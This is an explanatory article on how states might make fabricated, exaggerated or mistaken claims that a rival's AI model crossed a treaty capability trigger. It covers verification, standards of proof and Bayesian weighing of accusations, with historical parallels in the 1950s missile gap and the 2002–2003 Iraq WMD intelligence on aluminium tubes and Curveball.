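# False or exaggerated allegations that a rival state's AI crossed a capability trigger

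## Capability triggers and the kinds of false allegation

A capability trigger is a stated level of AI ability that sets off an agreed consequence once a system reaches it. In some proposals for international control of AI, that consequence is a conditional halt, which stops training or deployment only after a system has crossed the trigger. If a state could stop a rival's AI programme by showing that one of the rival's models had crossed the trigger, it might gain from claiming this even when it was false or nobody could verify it. Governments have made and tested similar accusations about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons for decades, though those cases are only analogies for AI.

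No international agreement with capability triggers is in force. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that rely on AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes that understanding. President Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". At the United Nations, Singapore has proposed a framework convention on AI safety, though its foreign minister thinks it is too late to ask for a pause (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). Secretary-General António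 Guterres wants member states to set up a framework with independent oversight by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

### Capability triggers and compute limits

Suppose a treaty sets a test on a simulated network of forty computers, based on an electricity company's, with a control server at the far end. An AI model starts with an ordinary employee's login and crosses the trigger if it takes over the control server in at least three of ten attempts, without human help and within a fixed limit on computation. Its developer must then withdraw it and stop training any successor until inspectors accept the safeguards. These details are invented, but a real trigger would need something like each of them. If the treaty said only "can carry out a serious cyberattack", the parties would argue about what counts as serious and how much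 human help is allowed.

Companies already apply comparable thresholds to their own models. In its September 2026 post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" cyber level of its safety rules. OpenAI wrote those rules and applied them to its own product, so the classification imposes no duty on any state.

A limit on training compute works differently. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model, usually abbreviated FLOP, and anyone with honest hardware records can work it out:

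operations = number of chips × operations per chip per second × share of capacity in use × seconds of training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at half capacity and low numerical precision, so they would reach the lower limit in 7.3 days and the upper one in two years. A numerical cap prevents disputes over wording. Scher and colleagues compare their limits to the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

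They would have preferred to limit capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before its developer trains it, so they fall back on compute as a proxy. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on keeping the option to restrain AI, builds on the same thresholds and argues for acting early because avoiding the training of dangerous models would cost far less than containing them afterwards. This is a serious objection to capability triggers, because a trigger like the one in the electricity example can only take effect once a model with the dangerous ability exists, at least as a half-trained version that somebody can test.

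Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, claim only that the size of a training run is sometimes a proxy for risk. The relation also changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²³ in two years and 1.2 × 10²² in four, which is near the bottom of the monitored band. This is why their draft also restricts research into better training methods. A capability trigger would not drift, because the test network stays the same however the developer reached the ability.

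One agreement can contain both. Under the same draft, a technical body could pause a training run of permitted size if monitoring showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The draft does not define "worrisome", so a party that wanted a rival's run stopped would have to argue about what counts as worrisome as well as about the facts.

A state can also make false accusations under a compute limit, for example by claiming that its rival is hiding a data centre. But inspectors who are given access can measure the chips, electricity and hours in dispute. To settle a dispute about capability, they need access to the model itself and a test that both sides trust. That trust is hard to establish because tests of AI models sometimes give wrong results.

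### Four claims in one accusation

Suppose Country A announces that Country B's defence ministry has a model called Heron, and that by 1 March Heron could take over the control server without help. Country A is making four claims, namely that the model exists, that a particular state or developer controls it, that it has the capability, and that it crossed the trigger by a particular date. The claims depend on one another, since a model must exist to have a capability and must have the capability to have gained it by a given date. Even so, the accuser can be wrong about any one of them while the facts behind the other three are sound.

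| Claim | How it could be wrong | What would still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The model exists | Heron is a plan that nobody has carried out. An older ministry model passed the test. | The ministry had a system over the line by 1 March. |
| Country B controls it | A company from a third country trained Heron and runs it on servers it rents in Country B. | Heron exists and was over the line by 1 March. |
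| It has the capability | Heron reached the control server on 20 February, but an engineer typed in a password halfway. | The ministry has Heron, and the run took place before 1 March. |
| It crossed the line by the date | Heron first succeeded in June, with better software around it. | The ministry has Heron, and Heron has the capability. |

An error in any row could apply the halt in the wrong place or start it without cause. The rented-servers case is a failure of attribution, which means identifying who is responsible for an event, as distinct from establishing that it happened. Country B would lose its AI programme for what a foreign company did, and the company could move its work elsewhere.

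The date of a crossing may decide whether there was a violation at all. If the treaty took effect on 1 April, a model that crossed the line in February may have been lawful when its developer built it. Dating a crossing is also harder than dating a missile test. Scher and colleagues point out that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better on an important test. Heron could therefore cross the line in June without further training, and a foreign laboratory with a copy might learn of it before the developer does.

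Confidence in an accusation should fall with each additional uncertain claim it depends on. If Country A's analysts are 90 per cent sure that Heron exists, and 90 per cent sure of each of the three further claims provided the earlier ones hold, their confidence in the whole accusation should be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. There is then roughly one chance in three that at least one claim is wrong. A minister who presents the whole accusation as being as certain as its best-supported claim has overstated it, even if every analyst did careful work.

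The claim about capability will seldom be the best-supported part of an allegation. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot reliably obtain detailed knowledge of each other's computations. A state can use its own satellites and intelligence services to learn the broad outline of a rival's activity, such as its investment in chips and power supply. A satellite photograph of a new data centre is decent evidence that Country B is building something large, but almost no evidence about what Heron does when given an employee's login.

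### Fabricated, exaggerated and mistaken allegations

A fabricated allegation is one the accuser knows to be false. For example, officials in Country A have read intercepted messages in which Heron's developers complain that it fails the network exercise every time. The officials forge a log of a successful run and pass it to a newspaper.

An exaggerated allegation goes beyond the evidence for it. For example, Country A has a genuine report that Heron got through half of the forty machines, and its analysts conclude that Heron might finish the exercise within a year. The foreign minister then tells parliament that Heron has crossed the trigger.

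In a mistaken allegation, the accuser is sincere but wrong. The analysts obtain an authentic log showing that the AI succeeded, and they report that it crossed the trigger. They do not know that the developers had switched off the network's defences that day to check their own equipment.

An allegation can also be true but impossible for the accuser to prove. Suppose Heron did cross the trigger, and Country A knows because an engineer in the laboratory copied the log. Publishing the log would identify the engineer. By the time any inspectors arrive, the laboratory has deleted Heron's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) and presents a weaker model under the same name.

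Whether an allegation is fabricated or mistaken depends on what the accuser believed, while how exaggerated it is depends on how far the claim went beyond the evidence. An exaggerated allegation can therefore turn out to be correct. If Heron had finished the exercise the night before the minister's speech, without anyone in Country A knowing, the minister would still have claimed more than the evidence supported. The people behind a government's accusation may also believe different things. An informant may invent a story for money, an intelligence agency may believe it, and a politician may leave out the agency's doubts. The accusation then combines a fabrication, a mistake and an exaggeration, each made by a different party.

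The forged log and the engineer's log can look much alike to a third country, which in both cases sees an accusation, a denial, and evidence that no outsider can check. Harack and colleagues think states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations, but could after five years of serious work. Scher and Thiergart list the difficulties one country faces in testing another's model: making sure it is the right model, keeping both sides' secrets safe during the test, and having a test that works.

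An innocent country can also have trouble showing that inspectors tested the right model. Country B can hand over Heron, and Heron can fail the exercise in front of inspectors, but Country A can still claim that the real Heron is in another building. The outcome then depends largely on the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be before a body may make a finding or impose a consequence. Under a very high standard, the forged log would not be enough to support a finding, and the engineer's log probably would not be either. A lower standard would help both the engineer's case and the forger's, unless inspectors have an independent way to tell the two apart.

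### Who hears an allegation, and what may follow

Country A currently has no treaty body to go to. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance in August 2025. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes their task as assessing evidence and building agreement among countries, which falls well short of ruling on a charge against a named state. The planned US–China incident channel would let one government raise a concern with the other in private. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely reason for a notification is an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. He noted that the two governments would first have to agree on a threshold. A capability that nobody has used does not leave the traces that a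 break-in can leave on the victim's machines.

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the accuser would raise its concern with the accused state and an executive council, which could approve a challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected site at another state's request). If the council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend stronger measures.

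Country A can show its allies secret material that it would never put before a council on which its rival sits. It usually wants practical help from them, such as joining sanctions or refusing to sell chips. No rule sets how good the evidence must be, so their response depends heavily on whether they trust Country A's intelligence services. The public at home sees the least evidence, because most of it is secret, yet voters and legislators may decide whether Country A funds a larger AI programme of its own or stays in the treaty.

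Responses to an allegation range from a request for clarification to an air strike. Even an inspection that finds nothing may expose some of the accused state's commercial or military secrets. Sanctions do harm for as long as they last. A halt may delay a developer by months that it cannot make up. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes proposals in which the signatories jointly hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any one of them could stop AI development by withholding its key. Country A could then impose a halt without persuading a council that Heron exists.

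Sabotage and force are the most severe responses. Scher and colleagues would permit cyber operations, the seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware as a last resort, where there is "credible evidence" that a state is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the rules. Their council would review each action for necessity and proportion, but the draft does not require its prior approval. They concede that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it thinks its own security requires. If Country A bombed the laboratory and the log then proved to be a forgery, the council could censure Country A and call for sanctions against it, but only after the laboratory had been destroyed.

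## Why a state would accuse a rival falsely

A state can benefit from a false accusation even if nobody proves it, because much of the benefit comes while outsiders are still arguing about the evidence.

### What the accuser could gain

The most direct gain is time. Suppose Country A's best models are six months ahead of Country B's. If Country A's accusation about Heron halts Country B's work for three months while Country A continues its own, Country A's lead grows to nine months. On the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra, head of national security policy at Anthropic, said that a lead of six to nine months in advanced cyber capabilities "really matters" for national security.

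An accusation can also win allies for sanctions. Controls on chip exports work poorly if a friendly country keeps selling. That country's government might refuse to stop selling over an ordinary trade dispute, but agree to stop once it hears that Country B has a model that can take over an electricity network.

Country A may itself want to train a model past the trigger. If it claims that Country B crossed first, it can present its own breach as a response, or use the claim as grounds for leaving the treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw if the member decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. An AI treaty with similar wording would let Country A decide for itself whether its accusation justified withdrawal.

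Another reason to accuse Country B is to get inspectors into its laboratories. Even if Heron does not reach the trigger in testing, the inspectors may learn how many chips the ministry has and how its engineers run their experiments. Country B can refuse the visit, but other governments may then take the refusal as a sign of guilt, even though an innocent state also has secrets to protect.

An accusation can win funding at home. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* attributes American threat inflation (presenting a danger as greater or more certain than the evidence supports) to an imbalance of interests. A few groups benefit from an ambitious foreign policy and exaggerate threats to promote themselves, while the costs are spread so widely that few people organise against them.

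A false accusation can also hurt the state that makes it. Allies may ignore that state's next warning, even a true one, and a treaty could add penalties. But these consequences may come years later, after the officials who made the accusation have left office.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and soon afterwards launched the first two artificial satellites. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. American politicians began to warn of a "missile gap".

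The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. A CIA paper that June accepted this as fact, according to an internal history by Parkinson and Potter (1975), *Closing the Missile Gap*. In August a panel of missile experts counted only 25 Soviet test flights, when they had expected 30 to 40 by then. They concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace, but still thought the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

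The agencies' main forecast, issued in February 1960, is available from the Office of the Historian as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. It covers missiles on launchers, since a missile in storage cannot be fired immediately. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented and gave higher figures for most years. Parkinson and Potter compare both forecasts with the numbers analysts worked out later in the 1960s.

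| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint forecast for mid-1961 was between 35 and 50 times too high. When the agencies made it, they had not identified any Soviet launch sites outside the test range. By September 1961 they had much better evidence. In the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), they cut their estimate of current strength to between 10 and 25 launchers and predicted 75 to 125 for mid-1963, when the actual number was 91. The Air Force still believed that the Soviets had about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and would have about 250 by mid-1963.

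Several parties gained from the overestimate. The Air Force built and flew American missiles and bombers, so a higher estimate of the Soviet force supported its case for a larger budget, as the journalist Fred Kaplan explained in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. Democrats used the supposed missile gap against the Eisenhower administration, and John F. Kennedy made it a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. Within months of taking office, Kennedy won two additional appropriations that together raised the defence budget by more than 15 per cent, according to the publisher's summary of Preble (2004), *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*.

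Khrushchev also gained, at least for a while, from exaggerating Soviet missile strength. Greg Thielmann recounts in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that when Khrushchev's son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. A government that boasts about its weapons, or its AI models, makes false accusations against it easier to believe.

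Eisenhower's officials could not easily answer the charge in public because, according to the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment*, they would have had to reveal how the United States spied on the Soviet Union. The Park Service adds that photographs from U-2 spy planes had already proved Soviet weakness, but the CIA's records show that the evidence was less certain. The planes had not covered the whole country, and intelligence agencies corrected their estimates only in 1961.

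It is hard to find a deliberate lie on the American side. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, later called the missile gap a myth created by "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals" in the Pentagon. Kennedy had received official briefings before the election, and the historian Dwayne Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, rejects the popular story that he was kept uninformed. But the estimates officials gave him were also too high. His campaign statements look more like exaggeration than fabrication, since he presented a Soviet lead as settled when the agencies had only forecast it.

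### How sincere analysts get it wrong

Worst-case analysis was one cause of the error. Until January 1960, the Pentagon gave Congress figures for how many missiles the Soviets could build, and critics compared them with the number the United States planned to build. Such a figure assumes that the rival favours missiles in every choice and that nothing goes wrong. The chances of independent assumptions multiply, as they did for the four claims about Heron, so four assumptions that each have a one-in-five chance of being right will all be right only once in 625 times. An analyst can defend each assumption as possible and still produce a very unlikely total.

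Analysts can also hold on to such forecasts despite contrary evidence. The missile gap was preceded by a "bomber gap", which arose partly from a 1955 air show where the Soviets flew the same aircraft past foreign observers several times. American analysts predicted 500 Soviet bombers. CIA economists then showed that Soviet factories could not be building so many. According to Kaplan, other analysts decided that the Soviets must be focusing on missiles instead, and kept the figure of 500.

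The CIA could not watch most of the Soviet Union, so its estimators also decided that the lack of firm evidence of deployed missiles did not mean there were none. Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, described this reasoning in a 1968 paper that the agency kept with its *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). The reasoning was fair up to a point, but if analysts count signs of missiles as evidence for a large force and never count the absence of signs as evidence against one, their estimates can only go up.

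Mirror-imaging means assuming that a rival thinks as you do. American estimators worked out how many missiles the Soviets would need to cripple American bomber bases and missile sites, and used that number to judge what they were building. They also expected the Soviets to build quickly while those bases were still vulnerable. Soviet leaders had instead decided to build only a few of their bulky first missiles and wait for a better model. The historian Tim Naftali, who has studied Soviet records, told the JFK Library audience that the Soviet leaders feared an American attack and were not seeking the ability to strike first.

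A further cause is that people blame analysts more for a missed threat than for a false alarm. Suppose an analyst thinks a missed crossing would be nine times as costly as a false alarm. If *p* is the probability that the rival has crossed the trigger, the analyst does better to raise the alarm whenever:

*p* × 9 > (1 − *p*) × 1

If the rule is to raise an alarm whenever the probability that a rival has crossed the trigger is above 10 per cent, an analyst who follows it honestly will sometimes raise an alarm that has a nearly 90 per cent chance of being false. This may be sensible if the alarm only leads to more surveillance, but not if a minister repeats it as a finding of guilt.

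In January 1960 Allen Dulles, head of the CIA, had to defend a less alarming forecast before a hostile Senate hearing. Senator Lyndon Johnson asked why the agencies had changed how they measured the threat, and a committee lawyer questioned Dulles at length. Parkinson and Potter think the senators' scepticism influenced the next several estimates. Kennedy publicly defended the same preference for more alarming forecasts, saying, "I want us to err on the side of security."

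Governments also underestimate their rivals. Wohlstetter (1974), who disputed that America always exaggerates, argued that for much longer than the three years or so of the missile gap, it underestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviets would deploy. Outsiders who had learned from the missile gap to discount every American warning would have been wrong for most of that period.

### Do leaders lie, or do they select?

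The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann studied a case in which he thought officials knew what they were doing. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, argued that the Bush administration chose its policy on Iraq first and then picked the intelligence that supported it. He gives four signs that separate threat inflation from ordinary caution:

- claims go beyond what disinterested experts find plausible;
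- officials assume the worst on many questions that have little to do with one another;
- they apply stricter standards to reassuring evidence than to alarming evidence;
- they argue in a circle, for example by using a rival's hostile intentions to prove that it has weapons and the weapons to prove its intentions.

Any one of these is enough to meet his definition. A foreign government can check an accuser's speeches for circular arguments and repeated worst-case claims without seeing any secret evidence. The joint missile forecast of 1960 would probably pass the test of expert opinion, since the outside panel had also expected hundreds of missiles.

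Kaufmann argued that open debate in a democracy had failed to correct the claims because the White House redefined the danger as a direct attack on America, controlled which intelligence became public, and had more authority than its critics. In his account, the press, independent experts and the opposition were too weak to make up for this, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made the public less sceptical. He thought that every condition except the shock of the attacks was built into the American political system, so similar failures could happen again.

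Not all scholars accept this explanation. In *Selling the Market Short* (2005), Krebs and Kaufmann gave competing accounts of the debate before the war. In a later volume that Thrall co-edited, contributors tested explanations based on international power, domestic politics, psychology and shared ideas, but reached no clear consensus on why the administration had succeeded. Kaufmann's claim that the errors did not come from the intelligence agencies is too strong, because official inquiries after the war found serious mistakes in the agencies' work. He also accepts that nobody can predict the future from a single case.

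In *Why Leaders Lie* (2011), the political scientist John Mearsheimer defines a lie as a statement that the speaker knows or suspects is false but hopes others will believe. He argues that leaders lie to one another less often than people assume, because rival governments rarely trust each other enough to be fooled on important matters. In his view, leaders lie more readily to their own citizens, especially in democracies, when they see a danger that the public does not take seriously.

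This is less reassuring when the lie is about a rival. Country B already knows whether Heron exists, so Country A cannot deceive it. Country A needs to persuade its allies and the members of a treaty council, who may trust it a great deal. Mearsheimer's definition also does not cover an official who believes an accusation, mentions only the evidence for it, and never checks the rest.

### How far an accusation should change minds

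A third country can ask how much more likely Country A would be to make the accusation if it were true than if it were false. A standard result in probability, Bayes' rule, turns the answer into a new level of belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(accuses if crossed) / P(accuses if not crossed)

P stands for probability. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9. The prior odds reflect what the third country believed before it heard the accusation, and the posterior odds reflect what it should believe afterwards.

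Suppose the third country initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Heron has crossed the trigger. It also thinks Country A would accuse Country B 90 per cent of the time if Heron had crossed it and 30 per cent of the time if it had not. The accusation then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3, or 3, from 1:9 to 3:9, which raises the probability to 25 per cent.

In a thousand imaginary cases, Heron has crossed the trigger in 100, and Country A makes 90 true accusations in those. In the other 900, it makes 270 false ones. So 90 of its 360 accusations, or one in four, are true.

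If Country A would make the accusation in 60 per cent of innocent cases, it makes 540 false accusations, and the probability that any one accusation is true falls to 90 in 630, or about 14 per cent. If it would accuse Country B just as often whether Country B was guilty or innocent, the third country learns nothing from the accusation, and the probability stays at 10 per cent. But if Country A would make the accusation in only 5 per cent of innocent cases, the probability rises to 67 per cent. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has enough comparable cases to measure the rates for AI.

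False accusations count the same in this formula whether they come from dishonesty or from mistakes. An honest government with poor intelligence may accuse innocent rivals as often as a dishonest one with good intelligence. Penalties for false accusations would make the remaining accusations more believable if they deterred a larger share of false accusations than of true ones.

An ally's support adds information only if the ally has its own evidence. If a second government with the same record as Country A reached its view independently, its accusation would multiply the odds by 3 again, raising the probability from 25 to 50 per cent. If its view rested only on Country A's report, the probability should stay at 25 per cent.

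### When the response is sabotage

A 25 per cent probability that a rival has crossed the trigger is a good reason to ask for an inspection but a much weaker reason to destroy a data centre, since three out of four such attacks would hit a state that had not crossed it. Yet some strategists expect states to attack before anyone can settle the facts.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a situation it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and go as far as bombing data centres. The paper argues that no state should be willing to make such a bid, because every state expects this response. It also argues that the major AI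 powers are already in this position, because large AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt.

States feel pressure to act early because they fear that a rival with a decisive lead would be impossible to stop later. The cautious analyst's calculation applies here too. A state that thinks a missed crossing is four times as bad as a mistaken attack would attack if it put the probability of a crossing above 20 per cent. It would act on an accusation that left it 25 per cent confident, but not on one that left it 14 per cent confident. If it thought a missed crossing was ten times as bad, its threshold would be about 9 per cent, and the original 10 per cent suspicion would be enough without any accusation.

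Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states cannot observe each other's AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. Chips and electricity are poor guides to what a model can do, and an important advance may leave few outward signs. A state could miss a real bid for dominance, or mistake ordinary research for one and attack without cause.

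Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, that intelligence services have many ways to learn about a project large enough to be dangerous, and that deterrence can work without perfect knowledge. The original strategy also recommends measures against misunderstanding, such as agreeing in advance which projects are acceptable and using AI to help with inspections.

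Inspections are a reasonable answer to honest mistakes if they come before the sabotage, but a weaker answer to deliberate accusations. A state that wants to damage a rival's AI industry for commercial reasons could claim to be enforcing deterrence, and an attack may destroy the evidence of whether the claim was true.

### Is the AI race another missile gap?

Several writers think that American claims about Chinese AI repeat the mistake of the 1950s. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of mental work. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* points out that the commission's 793-page report contains no evidence for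 this, and compares it directly with the missile gap. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* had made the same comparison in 2022, adding that a state can fake advances in AI fairly easily. (The Bulletin repeats a recollection by the former nuclear adviser Daniel Ellsberg that the 1961 estimate gave the Soviets exactly four ICBMs. The declassified September estimate gives 10 to 25, and the figure of four comes from later analysis.)

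Companies could also gain from such allegations. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes companies that used competition with China to argue for military contracts, export controls or lighter regulation. In January 2025 Wang, a co-author of the sabotage proposal, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the "AI war". He was then chief executive of Scale AI, which had received a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Transformer accepts that some people who talk about a race are sincere.

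The strongest evidence against the comparison with the missile gap is that Chinese models are close behind American ones. On the Freeman Spogli Institute's podcast, Sasha Baker of OpenAI put the American lead at around six months, and Chhabra of Anthropic put it at six to nine. Chhabra thought the lead would be nearer 18 months without distillation, in which Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones. These are opinions from companies that compete with the Chinese developers, and Anthropic campaigns for export controls. But outsiders can check much of the claim because many leading Chinese models are free to download and test, whereas officials in Washington could not test Soviet missiles in 1960.

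The comparison with the missile gap can still apply when the lag is short. The first Soviet ICBM went on duty in January 1960, only four months after the first American one. American analysts were right that the Soviets had a powerful, working missile, but wrong about how many they had decided to build. Claims about Chinese AI can be wrong in the same way, because a good Chinese model is evidence of what its developers can do but much weaker evidence of what the government intends. China's main AI plan concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI, according to Transformer, and the state has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. But the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, and the latest five-year plan mentions exploring ways to develop "general artificial intelligence".

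So the comparison works fairly well for claims that Beijing is racing to build AGI, but poorly for claims that Chinese models are nearly as capable as American ones, which are the kind a capability trigger depends on. If an American model crossed a trigger and Chinese developers were usually six to nine months behind, the prior for an accusation against one of them a year later would be much higher than 10 per cent. If the prior were 50 per cent, an accusation from the same accuser as in the first example would raise the probability to 75 per cent.

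## How the case against Iraq was built in 2002 and 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons under inspection. The inspectors left in December 1998, after Iraq had stopped cooperating, and did not resume work for almost four years. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), their most authoritative kind of joint judgement, that Iraq had biological weapons, had started making chemical weapons again and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

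The United States led an invasion in March 2003. Afterwards the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led search team, found no stockpiles of biological weapons, no substantial stocks of chemical weapons and no attempt to restart the nuclear programme after 1991.

Outsiders can trace this accusation from its sources to the public speeches more closely than most others, because governments later opened their files to several inquiries. The fullest account of the evidence is the *Case Study* published in 2005 by the Silberman-Robb Commission, which President George W. Bush had set up.

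### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001, American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of tubes made of a very strong aluminium alloy. They obtained samples when authorities overseas seized a shipment. The tubes could serve as the rotors of gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. They could also serve as the bodies of small artillery rockets.

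The CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) decided the tubes were for centrifuges. The Energy Department, which employs the government's main nuclear experts, and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) thought they were for rockets. The tubes were made of the same alloy and had exactly the same dimensions as those in the Nasser 81, a rocket Iraq already made. In 1996 Iraq had declared this use of the alloy to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN system's nuclear inspectorate. The Energy Department circulated the rocket's dimensions in August 2001, but the two main rocket analysts at the Army's intelligence centre later said they had not known them. Their centre advised that a rocket was a "highly unlikely" use. Because the centre was the government's authority on conventional weapons, its advice made the CIA more confident in its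 own view.

Tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory showed that centrifuges made with tubes this narrow could enrich uranium, but inefficiently. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of them to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, and it was ordering enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Energy Department pointed out that no country trying to acquire nuclear weapons had ever run that many centrifuges.

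The CIA also took the price of the tubes, up to $17.50 each, as a sign of their importance. An American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 each for tubes without the strict specifications Iraq wanted. In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested finding the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

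The rocket explanation also had gaps. Shortly before the war, Iraq accepted lower-quality tubes for the same rockets while still trying to buy the better ones abroad. The Iraq Survey Group attributed this largely to bureaucratic confusion and to engineers who tightened specifications because they feared a domineering superior. But an analyst in 2002 could have compared the tubes' dimensions with those of the rockets without knowing any of this, and the match should have counted heavily in favour of rockets.

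In the NIE, most agencies called the tubes "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear programme, and both dissents appeared in the text. The Energy Department still agreed that the programme had revived, because of other purchases and reports that Iraq wanted uranium from Africa. The CIA and DIA would not have reached that judgement without the tubes. The agencies therefore shared a conclusion but rejected one another's main reasons for it. A reader who saw only that "most agencies" agreed could not have known this.

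On 8 September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, told CNN that the tubes were really suited only to nuclear weapons programmes. The Energy Department had disputed this for more than a year, so she was exaggerating even if she believed it. A month later Bush said that America could not wait for a "smoking gun" that might come as a "mushroom cloud". In *Wyden Releases Additional Views on Senate Intelligence Report*, Senator Ron Wyden contrasts Bush's warning with the intelligence agencies' more cautious published view. In their classified estimate, the agencies expressed only "moderate confidence" in the nuclear judgement and thought Iraq was unlikely to have a weapon before 2007 to 2009.

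### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed summaries to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent nearly 100 reports to other American agencies between January 2000 and September 2001. Curveball described biological weapons factories built on trucks and claimed to have been at one in 1998 when an accident killed twelve people.

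Nobody in the American government properly checked who he was. The DIA officers who handled the reports saw themselves as a "conduit" and left it to analysts to decide whether he was credible. The analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically possible, and a trained engineer could tell such a story without having seen any such factory. The Germans would not let the Americans question him, partly, they said, because he spoke no English. An American official who met him once, in May 2000, thought he seemed to have a hangover and found that his English was excellent.

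More serious warnings about Curveball followed. In 2001 two foreign intelligence services noted that satellite pictures showed a wall across the route his trucks supposedly took through one site. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of what he said. That autumn, according to a CIA division chief, a representative of the German service told him over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and might be inventing his story, but that the service would deny this if anyone asked officially.

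None of these doubts appeared in the NIE. Earlier estimates had held that Iraq could have biological weapons, but the agencies now had "high confidence" that it did, and they attributed the mobile factories to several sources. Besides Curveball, there were three sources, each with one report. One of them came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that opposed Saddam Hussein. The DIA had warned in a May 2002 notice that he was a fabricator, but it failed to withdraw his report, and analysts began using it again in July.

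Curveball also influenced the assessment of Iraq's chemical weapons. A senior analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Then they reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too. The agencies presented these as separate findings, although an error in the first would weaken the second.

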